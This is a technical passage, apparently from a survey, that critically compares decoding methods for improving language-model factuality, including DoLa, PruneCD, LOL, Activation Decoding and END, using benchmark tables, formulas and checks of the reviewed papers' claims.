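The paper doesn't give a unit for the entropy, but it must be nats. A uniform distribution over the model's 128,256-token vocabulary has an entropy of ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76 nats, so an entropy of 11.75 is almost the maximum. In bits, the maximum would be about 17, and 11.75 would describe a much less even distribution.

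The gap of 0.012 nats also indicates that the contrast is weak. If the early-exit logits are roughly normally distributed, the gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15 in those logits. The early exit would then typically favour one token over another by a factor of about 1.25, so subtracting its logits could reverse only very close decisions.

The early exit's distribution is too flat, and it also ranks the tokens wrongly. On average, its top 25 tokens include fewer than one of the full model's top 25. Multiplying the early logits by a large enough constant would fix the flatness but not the ranking, so the sharper distribution would put more probability on the wrong tokens.

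Some of the problem may come from Hugging Face's version of DoLa, which *PruneCD* used for its generation tasks and which skips the usual rescaling. In Llama, the rescaling also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so omitting it can change the order of the tokens as well as flatten the distribution. It would be simple to repeat the measurement with the rescaling included.

The measurement also covers only the exits that DoLa's rule selects (layer 16, if it searches the upper half of this model). In the answer about matadors and red capes, every token's distance from the final layer was less than a fifth as large at layer 30 as at layer 16. A fixed exit at layer 28 or 30 might therefore be quite informative, and it is the obvious control for PruneCD.

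### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

PruneCD skips only a few layers, whereas an early exit at layer 16 skips every layer after it. At each skipped layer, the hidden state passes unchanged to the next layer. In one example, PruneCD skips layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 and runs all the others, including the upper layers that sharpen the prediction. The resulting model is weaker, but its output still resembles the original's.

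The example question is who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister. With plain decoding and with DoLa, the model answers Herbert Henry Asquith. Subtracting the pruned model's prediction instead gives the correct answer, Campbell-Bannerman.

To choose which layers to skip, PruneCD removes one layer at a time and measures the drop in MC1 on TruthfulQA. It then skips the layers whose removal lowers MC1 most, three to eight of them for the 8-billion-parameter model. Testing layers individually avoids the 35,960 runs needed to try every set of four out of 32, but it can miss layers that can compensate for each other's removal. An optional first step halves the number of layers to test by setting aside those that matter most for fluent text, because a sentence can be fluent and still give the wrong year. Leaving this step out made little difference to most scores.

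The score for each plausible token x is

log p_full(x) − λ · log p_pruned(x)

where λ sets the strength of the contrast. Token B overtakes token A when the pruned model favours A over B by more than the full model's ratio raised to the power 1/λ. With λ at 0.2 and a two-to-one lead for A, the pruned model has to favour A by more than 2⁵ = 32 to one. *PruneCD* uses such low values (0.1 to 0.3) on most tasks, so only a strong disagreement between the two models changes the output.

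On TruthfulQA, however, it uses values between 1.0 and 1.5. Above 1, the contrast would reverse the order of the plausible tokens even if the two models agreed perfectly.

### What pruning gains over DoLa

Each cell gives the scores for plain greedy decoding, DoLa and PruneCD.

| Plain / DoLa / PruneCD | TruthfulQA (open) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
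| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.3 / 52.6 / 79.0 | 67.0 / 67.3 / 67.5 | 37.0 / 37.3 / 37.6 | 75.4 / 73.4 / 76.6 | 77.2 / 78.2 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.9 / 53.4 / 60.0 | 52.3 / 52.3 / 53.4 | 30.8 / 31.0 / 31.6 | 67.0 / 68.5 / 69.9 | 66.0 / 66.4 / 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 37.6 / 51.2 / 58.1 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 34.2 | 18.8 / 18.8 / 19.4 | 59.2 / 60.4 / 61.7 | 35.9 / 36.4 / 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 59.8 / 71.2 / 77.3 | 65.6 / 65.5 / 66.6 | 34.8 / 35.0 / 35.5 | 73.7 / 71.0 / 74.3 | 51.6 / 50.5 / 54.1 |

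PruneCD scores highest in all 20 cases, but its most striking result, a 42-point gain on TruthfulQA, is also the least trustworthy. The gain comes mainly from informativeness, which rises from 42 to 85 per cent. An appendix explains that the model often writes "I have no comment" and then gives a reason for declining. The automatic judges rate such answers as both truthful and informative. These answers may be better than bare refusals, but the higher score doesn't mean the model answered more questions correctly.

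DoLa's gain on TruthfulQA is puzzling if its early exit is almost uniform, but the repetition penalty may explain it. The prompt contains "I have no comment", and Hugging Face's penalty normally applies to tokens in the prompt, so it would make that reply less likely. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would show how much of each method's gain depends on the penalty.

GSM8K is the best evidence, since its answers are numbers and PruneCD gains 2.6 to 4.6 points on all four models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PruneCD solves 56 more of the 1,319 problems than plain decoding, while DoLa solves 13 more. Most of the gain remains when the Llama models use layers chosen on TruthfulQA and a fixed λ of 0.2. With those settings, the gains are 4.3, 3.5 and about 2 points, from the largest model to the smallest. This result also casts doubt on the idea that the search finds layers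 that store facts, because layers chosen for their effect on misconceptions would hardly help with arithmetic unless they mattered more generally.

The improvement on the two trivia benchmarks is at most 1.1 points, so replacing the flat early-exit distribution with a far better one did little for simple factual recall.

*PruneCD* doesn't include SLED among its baselines. The nearest comparison is with results from the ActLCD study, where SLED added 0.7 points on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B. PruneCD added 4.3 points with the instruction-tuned version of that model. Because the models and prompts differ, this is only weak evidence that PruneCD has an advantage over SLED.

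The comparison with DoLa doesn't isolate the effect of the contrasted distribution either, because PruneCD also changes the contrast strength, and DoLa has no λ to tune. A comparison with the multilingual method of Zhu and colleagues, which also skips layers, is more controlled because both methods skipped the same number of layers and used the same λ. Only the choice of layers differed. PruneCD's choice was better by 0.1 to 0.6 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.6 to 1.7 on the two smaller ones. Choosing particular layers seems to bring a modest further gain once the contrasted distribution is reasonable. Comparing PruneCD's choice with randomly skipped layers would test this more directly.

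*DeCoRe* (2025) weakens a model by masking its retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch information from the context, instead of pruning whole layers. It then contrasts the masked model with the intact one. Its largest reported gain, 18.6 per cent, is on summarisation, where staying faithful to the given text matters more than recalling facts.

### The cost of a second pass

An early exit reuses hidden states that the model has already computed, but a pruned model has to process every token again. PruneCD puts two copies of the text in one batch, and the second copy skips the pruned layers. On an A100 GPU, PruneCD generated 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 35.8 for plain decoding and 30.8 for DoLa.

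As with SLED, memory traffic probably explains why a second pass adds less time than an early exit, since both copies of the model can share the fetched weights. The slowdown would be greater on a busy server, because skipping three to eight of 32 layers still leaves 75 to 91 per cent of the layer computations to repeat. The second copy also needs its own stored attention data for earlier tokens, so memory use grows with batch size and text length.

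### Adding an early layer to a stronger contrast

The weak side can also be a separately trained model. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Layers Matter*, build on an earlier method, ICD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on false answers and subtracts that copy's predictions. Their version, LOL, computes the same contrast at an early layer as well and adds it with a weight ω. With the terms rearranged, the score is

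(final + ω · early, original model) − (final + ω · early, false-answer model)

where each term is a log-probability. The original model's early layer thus counts in a token's favour, whereas DoLa counts it against the token. Chen and colleagues argue that a middle layer sometimes holds a correct answer that the later layers lose. A third contrast, with an added instruction to focus on factual words, completes the method.

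| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 43.1 | 61.3 | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DoLa | 43.0 | 65.8 | 35.7 | 76.3 |
| ICD | 61.8 | 79.6 | 58.9 | 77.4 |
| ICD with the early layer added | 63.8 | 80.6 | 60.7 | 77.9 |
| LOL (all three contrasts) | 64.5 | 81.1 | 62.3 | 78.3 |

Subtracting the false-answer model raises MC1 by almost 19 points, and adding the early-layer contrast raises it by another 2. On TruthfulQA, at least, the kind of distribution subtracted matters far more than the extra layer. This advantage is specific to the benchmark, because a model trained to give false answers suits a test of rejecting them. On GSM8K, all three contrasts together add only 2.5 points.

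The choice of early layer still has some effect. Chen and colleagues tried eight layers in two 32-layer models, and layer 24 worked best in both. Much lower or higher layers helped less. They ran this comparison on TruthfulQA itself, so it may slightly overstate the benefit of layer 24.

One of their StrategyQA examples shows why all these accuracy figures need caution: an answer can be marked correct even when the reasoning behind it is false. The question is whether pennies are commonly used in Canada. The plain model's output correctly states that Canada discontinued the coin, but ends with the wrong answer, "yes". With LOL, the output states that Canada does use pennies but that they are worth one Canadian cent, and ends with "no", which the benchmark marks correct.

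## Ranking tokens by entropy instead of subtracting a layer

Activation Decoding and END use a model's inner layers without subtracting anything. They keep the final layer's prediction and multiply each candidate token's probability by a factor that depends on that token's entropy:

score(v) = P_N(v) · e^(−λ · E(v))

P_N(v) is the final-layer probability of token v, E(v) is its entropy, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. Tokens with low entropy keep more of their probability.

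Both methods compute E(v) from the early-exit probabilities of a candidate token, such as "Olympia". Activation Decoding takes these probabilities at one layer and measures how unevenly they are spread across the words of the prompt. END takes them at the last position, where the model is about to write, and measures how unevenly they are spread across the layers.

Both entropies describe a single candidate token, while those in earlier sections describe a whole layer. To decide which layer to subtract, Das and colleagues use the entropy of each layer's next-token distribution, and Sakai and colleagues use the entropy of each layer's attention.

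### Entropy across the prompt

*In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, a different team from LOL's) introduced Activation Decoding. It assumes that if a model has learned the answer to a question, that answer should already have a high early-exit probability at some word in the question. For example, when asked which sense the medical condition hyposmia affects, the model answers "Hearing" with plain decoding. But the token "Smell" has a high early-exit probability at the word "Hyposmia", and Activation Decoding uses this to favour the correct answer.

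Let s(i, v) be the early-exit probability of token v at prompt position i in the chosen layer. Chen and colleagues call this the activation. They turn the activations into shares with a softmax over the positions and take the entropy of the shares:

a(i) = e^(s(i, v)) / Σ e^(s(m, v))

E(v) = −Σ a(i) · ln a(i)

The sums cover every position in the prompt. The plausibility constraint is the same as DoLa's.

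Chen and colleagues leave the model's own answer out of the calculation so that an early mistake doesn't reinforce itself. This also saves time, because a program can compute the entropy of all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA 2's vocabulary once per prompt and reuse the values. On 722 Natural Questions items, plain decoding took 168 seconds, Activation Decoding 207 and DoLa 222. The drawback is that a token's entropy stays the same throughout the answer, so "smell" gets the same advantage at the first word and the fiftieth, regardless of whether it fits the sentence.

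### A formula too weak for its results

The published formula can hardly change a prediction. Each activation s is a probability between 0 and 1, so e^s lies between 1 and 2.72, and the shares are always fairly even.

In a prompt of ten tokens, if "Smell" has an activation of 0.9 at one position and zero elsewhere, its entropy is 2.25. If "Hearing" has zero activation at every position, its entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. With λ at 0.5, this difference raises the probability of "Smell" relative to "Hearing" by 3 per cent, so "Smell" overtakes "Hearing" only if the gap was already that small. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the increase is below 0.4 per cent. For any activations and prompt length, two tokens' entropies differ by at most about 0.12. Even with λ at 1, the highest value that Chen and colleagues allow, the adjustment changes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at most 13 per cent.

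Yet on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model, Activation Decoding cut the share of "I have no comment" answers on TruthfulQA from 30.0 to 15.7 per cent. It is hard to believe that the model was that close to answering so many of the questions it had refused.

The algorithm in the appendix uses a different formula, which may explain the discrepancy. It skips the softmax over positions and sums −s · ln s directly. This version can change token scores substantially, but it no longer matches the argument. A token with no activation anywhere has an entropy of zero and gets no penalty. A token with an activation of 0.1 at six positions has an entropy of 1.38, which halves its score when λ is 0.5.

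This version could also explain the drop in refusals. The standard TruthfulQA prompt includes "I have no comment" among its sample answers, so the chosen layer may give "I" a moderate probability wherever a sample answer begins. The algorithm would then penalise that token. This is a guess, but anyone reimplementing the method should first check which formula the released code uses.

### Evidence that correct answers are sharper

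Chen and colleagues tested the underlying idea on CounterFact, a dataset of short prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They looked at the last token of the subject ("Beats Music") at layer 26 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They counted an answer as activated if it ranked among the 50 most probable tokens at that point.

When they judged the model's answers by hand, 81 per cent of the correct answers and 24 per cent of the incorrect ones were activated. In other words, 226 of the 247 activated answers were correct, compared with 52 of the other 118. In a larger set, where the wrong answers were exactly the false ones supplied by the dataset, the rates were 63 and 37 per cent. (The appendix gives this set 325 correct and 700 incorrect answers, while the table has the numbers the other way round. The table is probably right, because a model should seldom produce exactly the false answer that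 a dataset's creators picked.)

Activation thus carries information about correctness, but the final layer's probability already contains much of it. Chen and colleagues compared scores by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores better than a random incorrect one, with 50 per cent for pure guessing:

| Score | Supplied false answers | Answers judged by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer alone | 70.8 | 72.1 |
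| DoLa | 69.0 | 72.3 |
| Activation at the subject | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Final layer with entropy | 72.7 | 74.2 |

Adding entropy improved on the final layer by about 2 points. Entropy alone reached 75 to 76 per cent at layers 26 and 28 in telling the dataset's true answers from its false ones.

### Activation Decoding alone and with DoLa

Each cell below gives the open-ended TruthfulQA scores for plain decoding, DoLa, Activation Decoding, and DoLa combined with Activation Decoding. The models are the chat versions of LLaMA 2.

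| Plain / DoLa / Activation / combined | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.9 / 61.1 / 63.2 / 61.7 | 92.8 / 97.1 / 95.8 / 97.7 | 55.8 / 58.5 / 59.1 / 59.7 | 12.7 / 7.2 / 9.7 / 6.5 |
| 13B | 66.5 / 68.1 / 64.3 / 68.3 | 91.1 / 91.8 / 98.0 / 92.4 | 57.5 / 60.0 / 62.3 / 61.0 | 13.6 / 13.0 / 5.5 / 12.7 |
| 70B | 68.8 / 71.8 / 65.7 / 71.4 | 78.3 / 82.5 / 90.0 / 83.8 | 47.1 / 54.3 / 55.7 / 55.2 | 30.0 / 23.0 / 15.7 / 20.9 |

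Activation Decoding beats DoLa on the combined score at every size, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but on the two larger models this is because it answers more often. With the earlier correction for refusals, Activation Decoding raises the truthful share of the remaining answers by 1.7, 1.0 and 3.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 0.6, 2.1 and 8 points for DoLa. On multiple choice, neither method changes any score by more than 1.3 points.

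Three question-answering benchmarks use exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one article.

| Plain / DoLa / Activation / combined | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.4 / 45.2 / 46.4 / 46.5 | 19.6 / 20.4 / 22.5 / 22.7 | 21.8 / 22.7 / 23.0 / 23.0 |
| 13B | 63.0 / 63.2 / 64.5 / 63.6 | 23.8 / 24.5 / 25.6 / 25.5 | 33.1 / 34.6 / 35.9 / 35.0 |
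| 70B | 73.3 / 74.1 / 74.2 / 74.4 | 30.2 / 31.2 / 31.6 / 31.2 | 40.7 / 41.9 / 42.4 / 42.1 |

Activation Decoding beats plain decoding by 0.9 to 2.9 points and DoLa by 0.1 to 2.1. Combining Activation Decoding with DoLa scores below Activation Decoding alone in five of the nine cases, although Chen and colleagues write that the combination matches or outperforms the better of the two methods. Its largest advantage is 0.2 points, so there is little reason to run both.

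### Entropy across layers

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding (END) in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. They argue that no single early layer, as used in DoLa, suits every candidate token, because candidates gain their probability at different layers. END therefore gives each candidate its own score.

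For each candidate v, it takes the early-exit probability P_l(v) at every layer l in a chosen range and divides by the total:

q_l(v) = P_l(v) / Σ P_i(v)

E(v) = −Σ q_l(v) · ln q_l(v)

(The published equation for the entropy omits the minus sign. Taken literally, it would reverse the method and favour tokens whose probability barely changes.)

Suppose the range has four layers and a token's shares are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90. Its entropy is 0.43 nats, while a token with equal shares has the maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.39. END favours lower entropy, so it favours the token with the late jump. The next table applies this to three candidate answers for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.50 at all four layers, "Olympia" has the uneven shares above, and "Tacoma" rises from 0.001 at the first three layers to 0.06 at the last.

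| | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | **0.250** | 0.242 | 0.053 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.125 | **0.196** | 0.047 |
| Score with λ = 3 | 0.008 | **0.083** | 0.029 |

DoLa would again pick "Tacoma", but END keeps the final-layer probability in its score, so it would pick "Tacoma" only if λ were above about 8.7.

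Entropy ignores the order of the layers. E(v) measures how concentrated a token's probability is across layers, which indicates growth only when the probability peaks at the end. Shares of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 also give 0.43, so a token whose probability fell sharply would get the same factor as one whose probability had just risen. The falling token usually has a low final probability, which limits the effect of this error.

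DoLa rules out tokens that fail the plausibility constraint, but Wu and colleagues write that END keeps their original logits, which could also cause an unlikely token to be chosen. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.95 at all four layers and a rival has 0.03. Only the first word passes the threshold, and with λ at 3 its score falls to 0.015. If the rival kept its 0.03, it would outscore the first word. The working code presumably avoids this, since the output would otherwise go wrong at words that are easy to predict.

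### What END improves

Wu and colleagues tested END on five chat models. Each cell gives the TruthfulQA scores with plain decoding and with END.

| Plain / END | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | Refusals | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 58.4 / 66.7 | 80.5 / 94.1 | 39.4 / 61.2 | 20.3 / 5.5 | 33.5 / 34.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 60.5 / 66.6 | 86.5 / 96.2 | 47.4 / 63.0 | 13.6 / 2.6 | 35.3 / 35.4 |
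| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 63.7 / 69.2 | 73.9 / 92.0 | 37.7 / 62.6 | 26.8 / 7.2 | 37.3 / 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 70.3 / 76.9 | 80.4 / 96.9 | 51.2 / 74.1 | 26.1 / 5.3 | 48.7 / 49.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 / 70.8 | 66.8 / 88.9 | 40.8 / 62.1 | 34.2 / 8.6 | 42.8 / 42.8 |

The open-ended gains are large, and fewer refusals don't fully explain them. Among answers that aren't refusals, the truthful share rises by 8 to 17 points. The multiple-choice gains are very small, at most 0.9 points on MC1 (seven of the 817 questions) and 0.8 points on MC2 and MC3.

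If END made correct facts more probable than false ones, it should improve results at least somewhat when the model scores ready-made answers. Part of the difference could come from λ, which Wu and colleagues set between 1 and 3 for open-ended answers and between 0.25 and 0.5 for multiple choice and question answering. But they chose these values by validation, so a stronger adjustment presumably didn't help on multiple choice. END may instead mainly change how the model writes, producing fewer refusals and more detail, which the automatic judges score higher.

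A useful control would lower the probability of "I have no comment" by a fixed amount and leave the rest of the prediction alone. It would show how truthful the models are when they simply answer more questions.

Comparisons between END and Activation Decoding are also uncertain. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, Wu and colleagues report 46.0 per cent truthful and informative answers for Activation Decoding, 15 points below END. Chen and colleagues report 59.1 per cent for the same model and method, only 2 points below END. The scores for plain greedy decoding also differ, at 39.4 per cent in one paper and 55.8 in the other. Wu and colleagues used a newer GPT-3 model as the judge because OpenAI had withdrawn the old one. But the judge shouldn't affect how often the model replies "I have no comment", which also differs (20.3 against 12.7 per cent), so the prompts or the software probably differ too.

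This matters for the question-answering results, where END scored 46.9 on TriviaQA and 24.0 on Natural Questions, ahead of Activation Decoding by 0.5 and 1.0 points and of plain decoding by 2.5 and 2.2. All the baseline scores are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, which suggests Wu and colleagues copied them. If their own setup gives different results for plain decoding on these benchmarks too, the gains could be larger or smaller than they look.

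On FACTOR, END changed accuracy less than Activation Decoding did. END gained 1.7 points on the Expert set, 1.0 on News and 0.2 on Wiki, or four, ten and seven items respectively. Activation Decoding lost 6.4 points on Expert and 13.4 on News but gained 3.7 on Wiki, while DoLa lost accuracy on all three.

END runs at about the same speed as DoLa. LLaMA-2-7B-chat generated 39.4 tokens per second with plain decoding, 36.1 with END and 35.5 with DoLa.

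### When sharp growth marks a wrong token

A late jump in probability can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Wu and colleagues plot the most probable candidates across the upper layers at the step where LLaMA-2-7B begins to write "Sun Yat-sen". "Sun" rises sharply from a low value, but so do "Li", "Ma", "Lin", "Dr" and "Chen". The jump separates names and titles from ordinary words but doesn't identify the right name, so END must use the final layer to choose among these candidates, as plain decoding would.

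So END should help when the competitor is a vague or evasive word and do little when it is another specific fact. That fits the drop in refusals and the flat multiple-choice scores. If so, END also risks pushing the model towards names, dates and places even when it doesn't know them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that END can't add missing knowledge and that they have no clear definition of a "factual token".

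Two of Wu and colleagues' sample answers illustrate this. When asked what happens to a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River, the model with plain decoding declines to comment. With END, it says that the carp will probably die from a drop in water pressure at the top. Wu and colleagues call this answer reasonable and truthful, but the explanation is implausible. When asked what Nixon was referring to when he said "I am not a crook", the model with END gives the correct date, 17 November 1973, and then a detailed account of the Watergate break-in. Wu and colleagues count this answer as correct with extra detail, but Nixon was defending his personal finances.

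The clearest numbers are for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. END cut its refusals from 34.2 to 8.6 per cent, but untruthful answers rose from 26.4 to 29.3 per cent of all questions, so someone who prefers a refusal to a false answer would be worse off with END.

Activation Decoding runs a similar risk, because a strong association with a word in the question doesn't make an answer true. For example, "Seattle" is likely to have a high activation at "Washington" whether or not it is the correct answer. In the CounterFact tests, the subject activated 24 per cent of the incorrect answers in one set and 37 per cent in the other. On TruthfulQA, the method raised the share of untruthful answers by 2.2 percentage points on the 13B model and 3.1 on the 70B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method introduced these errors by turning refusals into answers, and report that correcting some mistakes often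 created new ones.

### The choices that remain

Neither method requires the user to find an early layer to subtract. For Activation Decoding, the user chooses a value of λ and a layer in which to compare prompt positions. END has more to tune than DoLa, because the user chooses a range of layers, a value of λ and a plausibility threshold, which Wu and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.1 by validation on each benchmark.

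Chen and colleagues tuned Activation Decoding in two ways. For the main question-answering results, they validated on each benchmark separately. They also picked one setting per model on TruthfulQA and reused it elsewhere: layer 26 with λ at 0.5 for the 7B model, layer 34 with 0.8 for the 13B model, and layer 70 with 1.0 for the 70B model. The gains over plain decoding in exact match were as follows:

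| Tuned on the benchmark / on TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +2.0 / +0.6 | +2.9 / +0.6 | +1.2 / +0.3 |
| 13B | +1.5 / +1.4 | +1.8 / +1.1 | +2.8 / +2.7 |
| 70B | +0.9 / +1.1 | +1.4 / +0.5 | +1.7 / +1.6 |

The larger models kept most of their gains, except on HotpotQA. The 7B model lost at least 70 per cent of its gain and fell below DoLa on all three benchmarks.

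The tuned settings vary a good deal. The code page for hkust-nlp's *Activation_Decoding* lists λ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 for the 7B model on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, all with layer 32, the last layer. So the best version of Activation Decoding for this model compares the ordinary final-layer predictions at each word of the prompt, without using an intermediate layer. This casts doubt on the idea that the useful signal lies in the middle of the network, although the larger models did best with layers a little before the end.

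Moving the chosen layer by two can matter as much as the choice of method. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA with the base LLaMA-2-7B model, Activation Decoding scored 29.0 on MC1, 46.9 on MC2 and 22.1 on MC3 using layer 24, but 28.3, 45.3 and 21.2 using layer 26. Plain decoding scored 28.5, 43.4 and 20.7, so switching to layer 26 removes the whole MC1 gain and more than half of the MC3 gain. In the same test, using entropy without the final layer's probability raised MC2 to 61.1 but lowered MC1 to 27.1. This suggests a length effect, because summed entropies aren't log-probabilities.

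Wu and colleagues report no comparable ablation of END's layer range or λ, and they don't give the values they selected. Both settings matter because, with L layers in the range, the adjustment can change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by a factor of up to L^λ. For 16 layers, that limit is 2 when λ is 0.25 and 4,096 when λ is 3. A λ that works for one range may therefore be far too strong for a longer one.

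The range also determines which jumps END can detect. If "Olympia" reaches its full probability by layer 28 and stays there, its shares over layers 28, 30 and 32 are equal, and END treats it like "Seattle". Starting the range at layer 20 would include the rise and distinguish the two tokens. Over the seven even-numbered layers from 20 to 32, "Seattle" would have an entropy of ln 7 ≈ 1.95, while "Olympia" would stay near ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if its earlier probabilities were small.

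The flat early exits that *PruneCD* found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would also be a problem for END and Activation Decoding. If every layer in END's range except the last were that flat, each plausible token would have nearly all its probability in the last layer, so its entropy would be close to zero. In Activation Decoding, a flat layer would give every token almost the same activation at every position. In both cases, the model would answer as it does with plain decoding.

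## How the results change with model family, size and depth

Nearly all the results in the DoLa paper come from the original LLaMA models. When Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models in 2025, they found a clear benefit on only one, LLaMA-7B, which was also the only model both studies tested.

### Ten models from seven families

The seven families are Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen 2. Seven of the ten models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other three have 70 or 72 billion. Most of the 36 models mentioned in the paper's abstract appear only in its tests of two other techniques.

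Da Silva and colleagues tuned every model as they did LLaMA-7B, first choosing one of four ranges of layers and then one of six values of α (from 0 to 0.9). The ranges were the bottom half, the middle half, the top half and all the layers for the smaller models, and the four quarters for the larger ones. All the scores below include the final softmax.

| Plain / DoLa (per cent) | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR News |
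|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 / 32 | 41 / 52 | 19 / 28 | 58 / 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 / 29 | 43 / 44 | 21 / 21 | 72 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 32 | 49 / 49 | 24 / 24 | 76 / 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 / 26 | 37 / 52 | 18 / 23 | 51 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 / 32 | 48 / 48 | 24 / 24 | 76 / 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 / 25 | 40 / 40 | 19 / 19 | 67 / 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 / 37 | 58 / 51 | 30 / 30 | 69 / 68 |
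| Llama 2 70B | 37 / 34 | 54 / 54 | 27 / 27 | 83 / 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 / 35 | 56 / 56 | 28 / 28 | 85 / 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 / 39 | 63 / 46 | 33 / 30 | 82 / 82 |

This comparison favours DoLa, because each of its scores is the best of nine runs, apparently chosen using the test questions. Even so, DoLa has almost no effect on five models and lowers at least one TruthfulQA score on three others.

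Most of the 17-point drop in MC2 on Qwen 2 72B comes from the choice of α. Da Silva and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because it gave the highest MC1. At α = 0.1, MC1 was only 1.1 points lower, but MC2 was 59.7 instead of 46.0. DoLa still scored below the plain model on all three measures at every value of α.

The appendix lists different plain scores for three models. For Qwen 2 7B, they match DoLa's bottom-half scores to four decimal places on all three measures, so they are probably a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, the appendix gives a plain MC1 of 36.8, which would turn DoLa's result into a loss of 1.5 points. For Llama 2 70B, it gives 35.0, which would shrink the loss to about one point.

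At the standard α of 0.1, even the best range lowered MC1 on nine of the ten models, all but Pythia. The drop may not come from the contrast, because the constraint's penalty on improbable tokens also affects these scores.

### Models where the contrast has no effect

On Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, DoLa's best TruthfulQA scores are within 0.3 points of the plain model's on every measure. On Mistral and OLMo, the MC1 scores are identical to four decimal places. DoLa probably hardly changed the scores, since a method that reorders tokens would be unlikely to help and hurt in such equal amounts.

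Nearly uniform early-exit distributions, like those *PruneCD* found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would have this effect. These best scores all use α = 0, so the constraint has no effect either.

The range search supports the same conclusion. On all three models, searching the bottom half of the layers gave exactly the same TruthfulQA scores as searching every layer. DoLa's rule therefore seems to have always picked a layer in the bottom half, where early-exit distributions tend to be flattest, even when every layer was available. On Mistral, searching the middle half gave the same scores as searching the top half, and the four ranges differed by at most 0.2 points on any measure.

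### Models where the contrast does damage

The choice of range mattered more for several other models than for those just discussed, although Da Silva and colleagues write that it made little difference. The next table gives FACTOR accuracy at α = 0.1 for the lowest and highest ranges, which are halves of the network for the smaller models and quarters for the larger ones.

| FACTOR News | Plain | Lowest range | Highest range |
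|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 58.5 | 62.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 46.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.8 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 66.6 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 69.3 | 67.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.2 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.8 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 82.2 | 80.8 | 61.9 |

On Qwen 2 7B, choosing the early layer from the top half lowers the score by 19 points. Searching every layer is just as bad, at 50.6 per cent, so the rule must usually pick upper layers when they are available. It does the opposite on Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo. The early exits in Qwen 2's upper half must strongly favour some tokens, because subtracting a flat distribution would do no harm, but those preferences don't help separate true statements from false ones.

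Pythia's result is the hardest to interpret, because its TruthfulQA score improves while its FACTOR score gets worse. The TruthfulQA gain comes from α = 0, where FACTOR accuracy falls to 28.3 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A contrast that mostly randomised the model's answer scores could produce both results. TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, which lower a model's MC2 under ordinary decoding. If a list has about as many true answers as false ones, random scores would give an MC2 of about 50, and Pythia's MC2 rose from 37 to 52.

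Llama 1 also reached an MC2 of 52, but scrambling explains its results less well. Its FACTOR accuracy at α = 0 was slightly above the plain model's, and it answered 50 more MC1 questions correctly.

### Why the families might differ

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers. Da Silva and colleagues reject this because, in their early-exit plots, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers start to rise at the same layer. They conclude that contrasting with an earlier layer gives little information about which answer is right.

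This is a reasonable explanation for the models where DoLa does nothing, but it doesn't explain why Llama 1 is different, because Da Silva and colleagues describe the same simultaneous rise in all four models in the main plot, including Llama 1 and Pythia.

The plots also use a scale from 0 to 1, which hides differences that affect the contrast. Suppose the final layer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.20, while an early layer gives them 0.0010 and 0.0001. Both early values would look like zero on the plot. But the wrong answer's probability grows 400-fold between the two layers and the right answer's grows 2,000-fold, so DoLa would pick the right one. Plotting log-probabilities would show whether such differences exist.

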